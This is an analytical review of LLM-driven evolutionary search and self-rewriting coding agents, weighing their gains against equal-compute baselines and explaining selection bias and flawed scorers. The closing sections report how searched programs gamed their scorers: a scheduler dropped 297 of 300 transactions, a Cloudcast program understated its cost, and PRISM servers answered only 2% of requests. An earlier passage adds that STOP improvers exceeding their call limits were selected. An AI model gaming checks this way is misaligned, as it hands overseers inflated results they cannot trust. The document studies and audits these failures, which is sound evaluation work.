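Erdős' minimum-overlap problem is a more extreme case. AlphaEvolve lowered the known bound by about 0.001%, from 0.380927 to 0.380923. For a mathematician this is a new result, but it would look like a tie in a table of ratios. Gideoni and colleagues avoid this by counting wins instead of comparing margins, but then a negligible win counts as much as a large one.

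Sampling's poor result on circle packing may be due more to the model than to sampling itself. In the $20 comparison, independent sampling with Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 2.632, most of the way from the grid to the record. On the Heilbronn problem in the same comparison, ShinkaEvolve led independent sampling by about 7%, not 23% or more. The prompts and evolutionary systems also differed, so the model isn't the only possible explanation.

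The last column of the table is more direct evidence that the model matters. On the three tasks that Oved and colleagues repeated with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average ratio at equal tokens was 1.30, compared with 1.02 for the same nine pairs with gpt-5-mini. On Cloudcast, evolution went from a near tie to a lead of more than 50%. But Claude Haiku 4.5 gave much the same results as gpt-5-mini on the two geometry problems. The claim that evolution's advantage largely vanishes therefore doesn't hold in general, though it does hold for four of the five tasks with gpt-5-mini if percentage of score is the right measure.

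### Keeping only the best program

Hill Sampling, a method from Beck and colleagues, removes almost everything from the evolutionary loop except the incumbent, the best program found so far. They compared it with repeated sampling, which always edits the starting program, and gave both methods the same number of calls.

As described earlier, Hill Sampling clearly won on circle packing and tied on sums and differences of sets. It also won on Erdős' minimum overlap, but less clearly, because repeated sampling also had a high average there, though none of its runs matched Hill Sampling's best. A longer search of 70 rounds of 512 edits, about seven times as many calls as in the comparison, then reached a bound of 0.380898. This improved on AlphaEvolve's bound by several times as much as AlphaEvolve had improved on the previous record.

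Counting calls is fairer here than in most evolutionary comparisons because each prompt contains one program under either method. In a very similar search, Xing and colleagues found that the number of arithmetic operations for a given model and number of calls varied by less than 15%, whether the search made all its edits in one round or one edit per round.

They also compared a single round of edits to the starting program with searches over several rounds. With Qwen3-8B and 128 calls, the best multi-round search scored 0.119 higher on circle packing and 0.102 higher on spreading out 16 points, on a scale where 1 matches the best published result. At 512 calls, its lead on the 16-point problem shrank to 0.016 because both methods were close to the maximum. Choosing the best number of rounds after seeing the results slightly favours multi-round search, but that probably doesn't explain the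 larger gaps.

Hill Sampling is a loop, though it is sometimes grouped with the simple baselines, so its win over repeated sampling is evidence for accumulating changes. On minimum overlap, Beck and colleagues also tried more elaborate loops that kept several good programs, added random or dissimilar ones, ran separate subpopulations, or showed the model each program's printed output. None was significantly better than keeping one program, and most did worse. Gupta and colleagues' test of 30 search setups is consistent with this. The results therefore support using a loop and keeping it simple, at least for searches that can make thousands of calls.

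These results don't show that Hill Sampling beats the best form of independent sampling. Repeated sampling always worked from the starting program, which pointed the search towards the wrong kind of solution on the sets problem. Hill Sampling's best score on that problem was 1.1095, the same as ShinkaEvolve's in the $20 comparison. Independent sampling reached 1.1237 when a stronger model wrote each program from scratch.

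Beck and colleagues also tested changing the model instead of the program. Their method, evolution strategies, makes 64 copies of the model with small random changes to the weights and has each copy write programs. It then moves the model's weights towards those of the copies whose programs scored well. On circle packing, this raised the average score but lowered the best one. The best program scored higher when they kept the random copies but never updated the weights. Repeated sampling from the unchanged model did better still, and Hill Sampling did best.

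A likely reason is that the updates reward programs that are good on average, while a search for a record needs one exceptional program. Training can also make a model's replies safer and more alike. But that doesn't explain everything, because neither rewarding the best of eight replies nor raising the temperature to restore variety solved the problem. The result also applies to only one way of updating weights. TTT-Discover, which uses reinforcement learning during the search, reached 0.380876 on minimum overlap, better than Hill Sampling, though with a much larger model.

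### A controller for a mobile network

Mathematical problems may be unusual, since models' training data covers many of them extensively. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari, 2026) tested evolution on a less familiar engineering task. A base station shares its capacity among services that each have a target speed. As a service's signal fades, it needs more capacity to maintain its target speed, and eventually no permitted amount is enough. A controller program decides which services to support and when to stop supporting one.

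In the main test, four services together needed at least 80% of the capacity, but only 70% was available to them. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the controller programs, and a simulator scored them. Independent sampling produced 64 programs. Evolution started with 16, then made 48 edits over 12 rounds. Each edit changed one of the four best programs so far, and the model received that program's code, its score and a summary of its behavior. Each method had ten runs, and the table gives the average score of the chosen controllers under 200 new sets of signal conditions.

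| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 0.158 |
| Evolution from scratch | 0.327 |
| Evolution from a simple fixed rule | 0.529 |
| An expert's hand-written rule | 0.613 |
| Evolution from the expert's rule | 0.677 |

The simple fixed rule scored −0.016, and a controller that could see the true current signal scored 1.052. Independent sampling gained little after its first programs, while evolution kept improving through all 64 proposals. Evolution's lead of 0.169 is only about twice its standard error, so ten runs leave some doubt about its size. The two methods were also given equal numbers of proposals, not tokens. If each edit used as many tokens as six samples, sampling should have had about 300 programs instead of 64. The extra programs would probably not have closed the gap, though, because sampling's scores had nearly levelled off.

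In an easier version with two services, none of 144 programs, each written in a single attempt, beat a fixed division of the capacity, but evolution found one that did. Many of the first programs included a rule for giving up on a faded service, but it was difficult to choose the signal level at which to apply it. The right level depends on the simulator's numbers, and scores and reports from earlier attempts help a search find it.

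The starting program made at least as much difference as evolution. Starting evolution from the simple fixed rule instead of from scratch raised its score by 0.202. The rule performed badly on its own, but it contained a formula relating signal quality to speed that wasn't in the task prompt. Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari didn't give the formula to independent sampling, so we don't know how much it would have helped there.

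Evolution also missed some easy improvements. In one evolved controller, the estimated speed for a strong signal was about five times the actual speed. Correcting a single number by hand raised the controller's score from 0.323 to 0.726 under the conditions used for the search. A longer search might have found the same correction.

### Which problems reward evolution

Evolution has the clearest advantage when the model can't know everything it needs at the start and learns it a piece at a time. Yang and Shi (2026) built tasks of this kind in *Lineage Is Memory*. In one, a program has to convert durations such as "1h 30m" and "PT1H30M" into seconds. The starting program handles only the simplest formats, and the model sees the others only in failed test cases. Each new format the program handles raises its score, so the score reflects partial progress.

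One study compared editing the best candidate so far with always editing the starting candidate, for the same number of evaluations. Over seven prompt and program tasks, editing the best candidate raised accuracy by 0.238 on average. Even when the version that always edited the starting candidate saw a summary of every failure, a loop that edited the best candidate and saw only four failures at a time beat it by 0.157. The loop keeps the rules it has already learned, so the cases they cover no longer fail and it can learn something new from the next four failures.

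A prompt task shows the mechanism clearly. The model had to sort bank customers' questions into 12 categories, but the category names appeared only in the feedback. When instructed to copy facts from the feedback, the loop reached 85.6% accuracy. The restarting version saw the same four names every time and reached 31.7%, close to the 33% possible with four of the 12 categories. Yang and Shi acknowledge that their setup favours methods that accumulate rules. They also allowed only 8 to 12 evaluations, too few for sampling to benefit from many attempts. The experiment shows how a loop can outperform restarting, but not how often real problems are like this.

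Xing and colleagues measured how much problems differ in this respect. They fitted their results to the formula

log(1 − V) = β + a log T + b log N + c log T log N,

where V is the score, T is the number of rounds and N is the number of edits per round. The left side is the log of the remaining gap to the best published result. If c is close to zero, doubling the number of rounds multiplies the gap by 2ᵃ, and doubling the edits per round multiplies it by 2ᵇ. With Qwen3-8B on the Heilbronn problem, a was −0.363 and b was −0.168. Doubling the rounds therefore closed about 22% of the gap, while doubling the edits per round closed about 11%. On circle packing the figures were 34% and 29%, so making more edits at once did almost as much as building on earlier ones.

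This agrees with Oved and colleagues' explanation of their Heilbronn results, that editing a good program on that problem keeps producing gains for a long time. On their other tasks, they found that sampling a new program worked almost as well as editing one and used far fewer tokens.

The pattern was different for spreading out 16 points, where c was clearly negative (−0.106 with the 8B model). Rounds and edits per round reinforced each other, and a balance of the two worked best. Xing and colleagues suggest that only one family of algorithms does well on each problem and that the model rarely chooses the right one for this problem. A search then needs many attempts to find that family before it starts refining, or it may spend its whole budget on the wrong algorithm.

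Evolution can't show an advantage when every method reaches the same limit. All three methods in the $20 comparison tied on the uncertainty inequality and on the 16-point problem, which Gemini 2.5 Pro evidently found easier than the smaller Qwen models did. A strong model can make a loop unnecessary by writing in one reply what a weaker model has to build up over many. That may be why evolution's lead was so much larger with Gemini 2.5 Flash than with gpt-5-mini. But the lead could also be larger because a model is better at editing, and the published ratios don't separate these explanations.

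This makes it hard to predict from the problem alone whether evolution is worth the compute. One test that takes little compute is to draw independent samples until the best score levels off, then use the same number of tokens to edit the best sample. If the edits raise the score more than further samples would have, the search can continue from there. If they don't, the best sample is still available, so little is lost.

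## Whether systems that rewrite their own agent code beat simple baselines

An agent is a program, so a search can evolve its code. In some systems the agent edits its own code, and the developers hope that a better agent will also be a better editor, which would speed up progress. Testing this requires two simple baselines. One spends the search budget on independent redesigns of the first agent and keeps the best. The other gives the first agent several attempts at each task, because a redesigned agent often does more work per task than the original. The developers' own experiments mostly compare one search loop with another. The one study with both kinds of baseline found no advantage for elaborate search, but its task suits voting across repeated attempts, and none of its systems edited its own code.

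### The Self-Taught Optimizer

STOP, which Zelikman and colleagues built in 2023, is the simplest of these systems. In each round, as described earlier, an improver rewrites its own code, and the best new version takes its place. Let u be a function that scores solutions to a task, s a starting solution, and I an improver, so that I(u, s) is the solution the improver returns. The improver's own score is its average result over n tasks:

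û(I) = (1/n) Σ uᵢ(I(uᵢ, sᵢ)).

After the first round, the improver follows whatever strategy the model has written into it. The model's input describes û as an average over tasks but doesn't include the tasks. STOP assumes that an improver good at the tasks will also be good at improving improvers, which isn't guaranteed.

The main test was a puzzle called learning parity with noise. A program receives 100 strings of ten bits, each labeled by whether a hidden subset of its bits contains an odd number of ones. A few labels are wrong, and the program has to predict the labels of new strings. In five runs with GPT-4, average accuracy improved over the first three rounds. With GPT-3.5 it fell, and only 3 of 25 runs gained at least 3%. GPT-3.5 often proposed reasonable methods, such as genetic algorithms, but implemented them badly. Average accuracy also fell with Mixtral, but more slowly, partly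 because many of its edits were harmless, such as better documentation.

The original improver scored 61% with GPT-4. Zelikman and colleagues also tested a greedy improver, which uses its whole allowance of calls, keeps the best solution, and starts again from it. It averaged 64.2% over ten runs, so about 3 points of any gain over the original required no self-improvement. They plot STOP's scores instead of listing them, so its lead over the greedy improver is hard to measure.

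They then took a good improver from the fourth round and tried it on five new tasks. The table gives average scores in percent.

| Task | Original improver | Improved improver | Starting solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3SAT | 21.2 | 75.1 | 0 |
| Parity without noise | 59.3 | 81.7 | 50.0 |
| Maxcut | 58.7 | 74.2 | 0 |
| String grid distance | 44.3 | 56.7 | 43.9 |
| Quadratic assignment (modified) | 20.6 | 22.1 | 20.4 |

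Both improvers had the same limit on model calls, but the original makes one call for a batch of candidates, while the improved version makes three, each at a different temperature. The improved version always starts from the solution it is given, never from its own candidates, and returns the best one it finds. Four rounds of self-improvement had therefore produced best-of-n with three times as many samples. Under the limits printed in the paper's appendix, of five calls with up to five samples each, the original would draw 5 samples and the improved version 15.

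Extra samples could explain some of these gains, but probably not all. If one batch averages 21.2% on 3SAT, the best of three such batches can average at most 1 − (1 − 0.212)³, or 51%, however the scores are distributed. The improved version reached 75.1%, so unless these averages are very noisy, the new temperatures or some other change to the request also helped. On parity without noise, the same ceiling is 93% and the improved version scored 81.7%, so extra samples alone could account for that score.

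The table also leaves out the GPT-4 calls used in the search, about 3,000 per round or 12,000 over four rounds. These calls matter less if people use the result many times, as with an optimized prompt. But a fair test would still triple the original improver's samples to 15, which a user could have done by changing a line or two of its code.

The search also favours improvers that use more compute. When Zelikman and colleagues didn't strictly enforce the limits on calls, improvers that exceeded the limits scored higher, so the search selected them.

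### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine, from Zhang and colleagues, applies the idea to a full coding agent. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help, but it relies on tests instead of proofs. Its first agent has one tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting files. In each iteration, the system draws an agent from an archive. A second model, o1, reads the log of a task the agent failed and suggests one general improvement, which the agent then makes to its own code. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks and, if it passes that check, 50 more. It joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it performs worse than its parent.

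Zhang and colleagues ran this for 80 iterations, producing 80 new agents. On SWE-bench, where an agent has to fix reported problems in real Python projects, the score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% with agents powered by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenHands, a hand-built agent, solved 51.0% of the same tasks with the same model. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score on the full benchmark rose from 14.2% to 30.7% with o3-mini attempting the exercises. The best agent had scored 38.0% on the 50 exercises used in the search.

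Zhang and colleagues also ran two main controls and a greedy version. The table shows what each changes. Its last row is the independent baseline, which they didn't run.

| Version | Which agent makes the edit | Which agent it edits | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | One drawn from the archive | Itself | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Greedy | The best so far | Itself | 39.7% | 30.0% |
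| No self-improvement | The first agent | One drawn from the archive | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | The latest working agent | Itself | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Independent redesigns | The first agent | Itself | – | – |

The control without self-improvement tests whether improved agents make better editors. The first agent edits later agents, so good changes still accumulate, unlike in independent sampling. The control without an archive is a weak form of hill-climbing because it continues from the newest working agent, even when that agent is worse than its parent. The greedy version continues from the best agent and recovers 16.7 of the 27 points that the control without an archive lost on SWE-bench, so the archive's advantage over hill-climbing from the best agent is about 10 points.

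The budgets weren't equal either. Every version had 80 iterations, but a run of the full system on SWE-bench cost about $22,000 and a run of either main control about $10,000. One reason is that 51.3% of the full system's new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% in each control, so more of them went on to the longer tests. Testing an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks costs about $350, so the $12,000 difference would have paid for about 34 more such tests. Zhang and colleagues reply that a method that keeps improving is worth more than a cheaper one that stalls, and gains did taper off early in the control without self-improvement. Running the controls until they had spent $22,000 would have shown whether the full system still wins on an equal budget.

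Chance is less of a problem on Polyglot than the small sample suggests. The full system beat the version without self-improvement by 10 points, which is only five exercises out of 50. But three runs of the full system averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so 28.0% and 30.0% would both be unusually low scores for it. Zhang and colleagues don't report repeated runs of the controls, or any repeated runs on SWE-bench.

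None of the versions tests the other simple baseline, repeated attempts by the first agent. That baseline matters because some of the changes the system found were forms of repeated sampling. The best SWE-bench agent tries again if its edit is empty or changes only test files, up to three attempts in total. Other changes made an agent attempt a task several times and had another model choose the best solution. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the better agents cost more to run than the first. If the first agent had a 20% chance of solving each task, three attempts per task and a perfect judge would solve 49% of them. The real figure would be lower, because the first agent would almost never solve some tasks and judges make mistakes. Still, part of the rise from 20% to 50% may come from more compute per task.

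Other changes can't be explained that way. The system let the editing tool show selected lines and replace a piece of text, where the original could only show or overwrite a whole file. There is also good evidence that the SWE-bench agent's gain wasn't just luck on the tasks used to select it. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, it solved 59.5% of the tasks, compared with 19.0% for the first agent. It also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, a benchmark the search had never used, which was twice the first agent's score.

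The Polyglot agent transferred less well to other models. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet it scored 33.3%, compared with 32.0% for the first agent. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet the scores were 36.8% and 35.6%. Most of what the search found on Polyglot therefore helped mainly o3-mini. Switching the first agent from o3-mini to Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised its score by 17.8 points, slightly more than all 80 iterations of the search did.

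### Its successors

Most systems built on the Darwin Gödel Machine change how the next agent is chosen or what information the editor gets. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes three such systems. The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent partly by its descendants' results, Group-Evolving Agents lets agents from different branches share improvements, and the Red Queen Gödel Machine adds a reviewer that evolves alongside the coding agent.

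Published scores aren't enough to rank systems that rewrite their own agent code, because the systems use different models, tasks and first agents. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) collects several of these scores, including a rise from 17% to 53% for the Self-Improving Coding Agent on a random subset of SWE-bench and a final score of 56.7% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine on 60 tasks. The Mendel Gödel Machine reached 78.3%, but its first agent had already solved 68.3%, more than the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent did.

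In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the step that decides what to improve, and the system can't change it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) addressed this limit in *Hyperagents*. A hyperagent contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which edits the code of both. They ran each method five times and matched the number of iterations, not tokens or dollars. On Polyglot, 80 iterations raised the hyperagent's score on the full benchmark from 8.4% to 26.7%, roughly the same improvement as the Darwin Gödel Machine's.

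They also ran 100 iterations on two other tasks at once: predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and writing reward functions for training a simulated robot. The table gives median test scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents, fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
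| Hyperagents, no archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Existing hand-made solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

Hyperagents did significantly better than both of its own controls, but not significantly better than a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to these tasks. The result still suggests that Hyperagents can do this adapting itself.

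The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 on paper review is misleading. Zhang and colleagues explain that the first agent scored 0.0 because its replies weren't in the required format. Judging from accuracy figures in notes that one agent saved during the search, about half the papers it saw were accepted, so a program that always answered "accept" would score about 0.5. The two controls had medians of 0.0, so most of their runs probably never fixed the format. A first agent with a working output format, or a majority vote over its answers, would have been a much more informative baseline.

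The best evidence that the meta agent had improved comes from moving it to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The researchers kept the meta agent fixed and gave it 50 iterations to improve a task agent. The original meta agent had a median gain of 0.0, and one from the earlier runs gained 0.620, even though both started from the original task agent. Moving only the task agent from the earlier runs gained 0.100. Most of the improvements that helped with grading were therefore in the meta agent, which had gained features such as a record of past scores and a memory of what had worked.

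This comparison doesn't count the 100 iterations used to develop the meta agent. In a longer test, a full hyperagent from the earlier runs scored 0.640 after 200 iterations, while a run from scratch scored 0.610, a difference that was not significant. Including its development, the transferred meta agent therefore needed 150 iterations to reach about the same score a new system reached in 200. Reusing the meta agent on many tasks would further reduce the average number of iterations needed per task.

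Another run started from ProofAutoGrader, a human-built grader, so it didn't have to learn the output format first. After 200 iterations, accuracy on the full grading benchmark had risen from 56.1% to 60.1%. A majority vote over several ProofAutoGrader runs would have been an easy baseline to add, because the grades come from a short list of possible values.

### A closer match between two self-rewriting systems

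Liu, Liu and colleagues (*Mendel Gödel Machine*, 2026) matched budgets more carefully. They compared their system with the Huxley-Gödel Machine, using the same model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the same initial agent. Each system got 24 edits and 200 evaluations, where an evaluation is one agent's attempt at one task. Total running times were within about 10% of each other, and the different operations used similar numbers of tokens on average.

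The two systems give the editor different inputs. In the Huxley-Gödel Machine, each edit starts from one failed attempt. The Mendel Gödel Machine can also show the editor one agent's attempts at two tasks, to find a shared weakness, or two agents' attempts at the same task, so that one agent can learn from the other. These comparisons use stored attempts, so they require no new evaluations. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved. In the last two rows, the agents came from the Polyglot search and had no further training on the new tasks.

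| Benchmark | First agent | Huxley-Gödel Machine | Mendel Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 68.3 | 73.3 | 78.3 |
| Polyglot | 50.8 | 77.9 | 93.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 16.7 | 13.3 | 26.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 41.7 | 43.3 | 55.0 |

The lead on SWE-bench is only three tasks out of 60, which could easily be chance. On Polyglot it is about nine tasks, and there is also a lead on the two unseen benchmarks. Removing the comparison between tasks lowered the Polyglot score to 79.7%, and removing the comparison between agents lowered it to 74.6%, slightly below the Huxley-Gödel Machine's score. This suggests that the information from these comparisons improved the edits. Liu and colleagues say that the expense of the experiments limited how many independent runs they could report, so the exact contribution of each part is uncertain.

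However, both systems accumulate edits, so the experiment doesn't show how much accumulation helped. The 42-point gain on Polyglot took no more than 24 edits. If one or two edits produced most of the gain, 24 independent redesigns of the first agent might have found something nearly as good. 200 evaluations would have been enough to test them, at about eight per redesign.

### Agent design against random search and voting

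Gideoni and colleagues compared two systems that design agent scaffolds, ADAS (Automated Design of Agentic Systems) and ShinkaEvolve, with random search, a simple baseline in which a model writes each scaffold independently. They used mathematics questions, not coding tasks. In ADAS, a fixed agent writes new agents as code, tests them, and uses the results to write better ones. The Darwin Gödel Machine's control without self-improvement copies this approach.

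The scaffolds used GPT-4.1-nano to answer AIME questions. The researchers took each search's best scaffold on the 2024 questions and tested it on the 2025 questions. Random search got 50 evaluations, compared with about 60 for ShinkaEvolve and up to 90 for ADAS. The researchers also wrote two scaffolds by hand, which took a majority vote over five or ten answers.

All three scaffolds found by search lost more than 10 points between the 2024 and 2025 questions. The majority votes lost only about 5, so harder questions can't explain the whole drop. The scaffolds were selected using small, noisy tests, which made the winners look better than they were. When Gideoni and colleagues repeated each evaluation ten times, the scaffolds' 2024 scores fell, and the apparent difference between ShinkaEvolve's score and random search's disappeared. They estimated a probability of 0.49 that ShinkaEvolve's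 scaffold would beat random search's in a single evaluation.

No searched scaffold beat the majority vote over ten answers. The best one came from random search with a better testing procedure, which gave every scaffold a short test and only the promising ones a longer test. It tied with the vote, with a 49.5% probability of doing better. The vote takes only a few lines of hand-written code and no search, but it needs ten calls for every question, so a searched scaffold that needed fewer could still use less compute per question.

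AIME favours voting because every answer is a whole number. A coding agent would instead have to use tests or a model to choose among its attempts. The experiment also used only one small model, and neither ADAS nor ShinkaEvolve rewrites the agent that designs the scaffolds. The experiment is therefore good evidence that elaborate scaffold searches can fail to improve on random search, but it doesn't show how the Darwin Gödel Machine would do against the same baselines.

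### AI assistance with research at Anthropic

It is also hard to separate the causes of gains when AI helps with a whole company's research. In November 2026, METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Outside readers can't check how well the assessment separates AI assistance from growth in computing, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A compute-matched test would need similar research teams with equal computing, some working without AI, and a single company's history doesn't provide that comparison.

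## How chance and flawed scoring inflate reported gains

Equal compute doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because every search picks the candidate with the highest score. That candidate may be the best, or it may have scored highest by luck or by exploiting a fault in the scorer. Luck helps explain why the evolved scaffolds lost so much accuracy from one year's AIME questions to another's, and why about half of the optimized prompts in one experiment did worse than the original.

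### Picking the best of many noisy scores

Suppose a search writes 100 prompts that are all equally good, each with a true accuracy of 50%. If it scores each prompt on 20 questions, the standard error of a score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 20) = 0.112,

or about 11 points. The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The winning prompt therefore scores about 78%, which is 28 points too high, and on new questions it would fall back to 50%. This excess is selection bias, also known as the winner's curse.

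With 100 questions per prompt, the standard error is 5 points and the excess is about 12.5. Halving the excess takes four times as many questions. The number of candidates matters less. With 20 questions, going from 10 candidates to 1,000 raises the excess from about 17 points to about 36.

Real candidates differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for that part. If s is the standard deviation of the candidates' true accuracies and e is the standard error of each score, the real share of the winner's lead over the average candidate is

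s² / (s² + e²).

If s is 5 points, the top-scoring of 100 prompts leads the average by about 31 points on a 20-question test, but only 5 of those points are real. On a 100-question test it leads by 18 points, of which 9 are real. With a larger test, the measured lead is therefore less inflated and the selected prompt is better.

These figures assume that each prompt's luck is independent. Most searches score every candidate on the same questions, so the candidates share some of their luck. Unusually easy questions inflate every score without helping any one prompt win, so only the luck specific to each prompt creates selection bias. If any two prompts' scores have correlation ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.5 reduces 28 points to about 20.

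### The size of the error in real loops

Hu and Tang measured the error in loops where small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions. Each round produced four candidates, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current instructions on a fixed set of questions. The researchers ran four combinations of model and task, eight times each, and scored the final instructions on 600 held-out questions. The loop's own final score was 13 to 20 points too high when the fixed set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points too high when it had 256.

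On Banking77, where the model sorts bank customers' messages by intent, the reported gain for loops with 16 questions was 12.5 points, but held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points. Noise sometimes also reduced real accuracy. On the question-classification task TREC, the smallest model gained 24.2 held-out points when selection used 256 questions and 13.7 when it used 16, though the larger set required 16 times as many evaluations. On GSM8K, the size of the set made no clear difference.

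### Remedies and their cost

The simplest remedy is a held-out test set that the search never uses. Acharya, Studans and colleagues (2026) point out in *SPLICE* that picking the prompt with the highest validation score in the search's history biases that score upward, but not the prompt's score on separate test questions. The test score becomes biased too if researchers use it to choose between candidates.

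A small held-out test takes little compute. Hu and Tang scored the starting and current instructions on 64 questions that the search had not used. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number in a 16-question search. It removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. But an error of 5.7 points is still as large as many real gains, and measuring a gain of a few points takes a few hundred questions.

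Re-scoring the finalists on new questions helps the search choose a prompt, while a held-out test only corrects the reported score. In the example with 100 equal prompts, suppose the search scores its top ten on 200 new questions each and uses only those scores to pick the winner. This adds 2,000 evaluations to the original 2,000 and reduces the excess from 28 points to about 5. Scoring all 100 prompts on 200 questions each would take 20,000 evaluations.

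Re-scoring every candidate in every round takes much more compute. Acharya and colleagues consider a search with up to 16 candidates per round. Their formula requires at least 145 new examples per candidate to guarantee at most a 5% chance that the best candidate's true accuracy falls by more than 20 points in a round. They therefore score each candidate once and keep the score.

Repeating questions averages out randomness in the model's replies but not in the choice of questions, so it helps less than adding new ones. AIME 2025 has 30 questions, and Gideoni and colleagues estimate that each would need more than 60 repeats to bring the standard deviation of the accuracy down to half a percentage point, which would take over 20 times the usual compute. For final results, they recommend at least 300 evaluations, or ten repeats of each AIME 2025 question.

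Even a precise score for one winner doesn't measure how well the next search would do. Measuring that takes several complete runs, and five runs use five times as much compute as one. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses less compute and covers part of this uncertainty. It freezes the shortlist from a finished search and repeatedly splits a separate pool of questions in two. One part determines how much weight each candidate gets, and the other scores the weighted choice. The method then calculates an interval by randomly reweighting the questions. The interval accounts for luck in choosing from the shortlist but not for luck in the search that produced it.

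Comparisons between two finished prompts should use the same questions for both. If the prompts disagree on a share q of n questions and their accuracies differ by d, the standard error of the difference is

√((q − d²) / n).

Suppose two prompts score 60% and 65% on the same 200 questions and disagree on 15% of them. A paired comparison, which uses the difference on each question, gives a 95% interval of about plus or minus 5.3 points around the 5-point gain. Treating the two scores as independent would widen that to plus or minus 9.5 points. Pairing requires no extra evaluations, but even the paired interval just includes zero.

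To compare methods with several runs each, Gideoni and colleagues recommend the probability of improvement, the chance that a run of one method beats a run of the other, with ties counting as half. If method A scores 60, 70 and 80 and method B scores 65, 65 and 75, A wins five of the nine pairings, or 56%. A method that always wins by a tiny margin would get 100%, so the size of the difference still matters.

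Researchers have also tried to remove luck during the search. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) compares each edit with the current version on the same questions and ignores those that both get right or both get wrong. The test starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 when only the edit is right and by 0.5 when only the current version is right, and accepts the edit if the stake reaches 20. An edit that isn't an improvement has at most a 5% chance of being accepted.

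ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction in the starting prompt, so that removing it would be one large, real improvement. The ordinary keep-if-better rule accepted about three edits per run, and 30% to 42% of them brought no real gain. PACE accepted only the real improvement and used about 18% fewer evaluations.

However, Hu and Tang found that none of the stricter rules they tested reliably improved complete runs. With 16 questions, runs that used a standard significance test ended 7.4 and 12.3 points below keep-if-better on TREC, because the test rejected too many real improvements. Using the extra evaluations for a larger held-out test of the final result seems safer than applying a stricter rule to a small set.

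### The scheduler that skipped 297 of 300 transactions

More questions don't help when the scorer is wrong. In the transaction-scheduling task, a program has to order the transactions in each of three 100-transaction workloads so that they finish quickly. The score is 1,000,000 / (1 + makespan), where makespan is the time the schedule takes. The scorer checks that the program's list is a valid ordering of the transactions it contains, but not that it contains all of them.

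AdaEvolve's best program scheduled one transaction from each workload and dropped the other 99, which gave it a makespan of 46 and a score of 21,277. Oved and colleagues first reported this exploit in *Evolution or Illusion?*, but they kept the official scorer so that their results stayed comparable with earlier work. AdaEvolve came first with an average of 4,766 per run, although only 2 of its 40 runs used the exploit. If both scored about 21,277, the other 38 averaged about 3,900, which would have put AdaEvolve last, behind EvoX (4,255) and OpenEvolve (4,229).

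Oved and colleagues re-ran the programs and counted the scheduled transactions for their later token comparison. The last two columns show each system's score divided by the score of independent sampling with the same number of tokens.

| System | Best score in 40 runs | Transactions scheduled | Ratio before audit | Ratio after audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaEvolve | 21,277 | 3 of 300 | 5.06 | 1.02 |
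| OpenEvolve | 4,973 | about 255 of 300 | 1.14 | 1.02 |
| EvoX | 4,386 | 300 of 300 | 1.04 | 1.04 |

The audit re-ran a program only when that program would have become the best valid one in its run, so it needed about six re-runs per search instead of 200. But an audit afterwards can't recover compute that a search has already wasted. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, and over a third of all candidates had the exploit's score. With a sound scorer from the start, that run might have found a better schedule.

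Cloudcast, the data-transfer task, had a subtler fault. Its simulator calculated a plan's cost from network data that the program submitted, not from the real network, so a program could deliver all the data and still understate the cost. Rerunning such a program gave the same false cost, so Oved and colleagues had to compare the submitted network with the real one. EvoX's best program understated its cost this way, and removing it lowered EvoX's ratio from 1.08 to 1.05.

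### Why longer searches find more flaws

If each new program has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exploiting the scorer, 200 programs have a 2% chance of including an exploit and 8,000 have a 55% chance. Since the search returns the highest-scoring program, one exploit is enough to decide the result. An evolutionary search can also copy the exploit, as happened in the run with 69 identical exploits.

Both sides of a comparison therefore need the same audit. PRISM's scorer accepts a server that answers only 2% of requests, and in 22 of 120 evolutionary runs the highest-scoring program failed a check on its success rate. Oved and colleagues could filter out these programs because the logs recorded that rate. If they had filtered only the evolutionary runs, a similar program among the independent samples could have made sampling look better than evolution.

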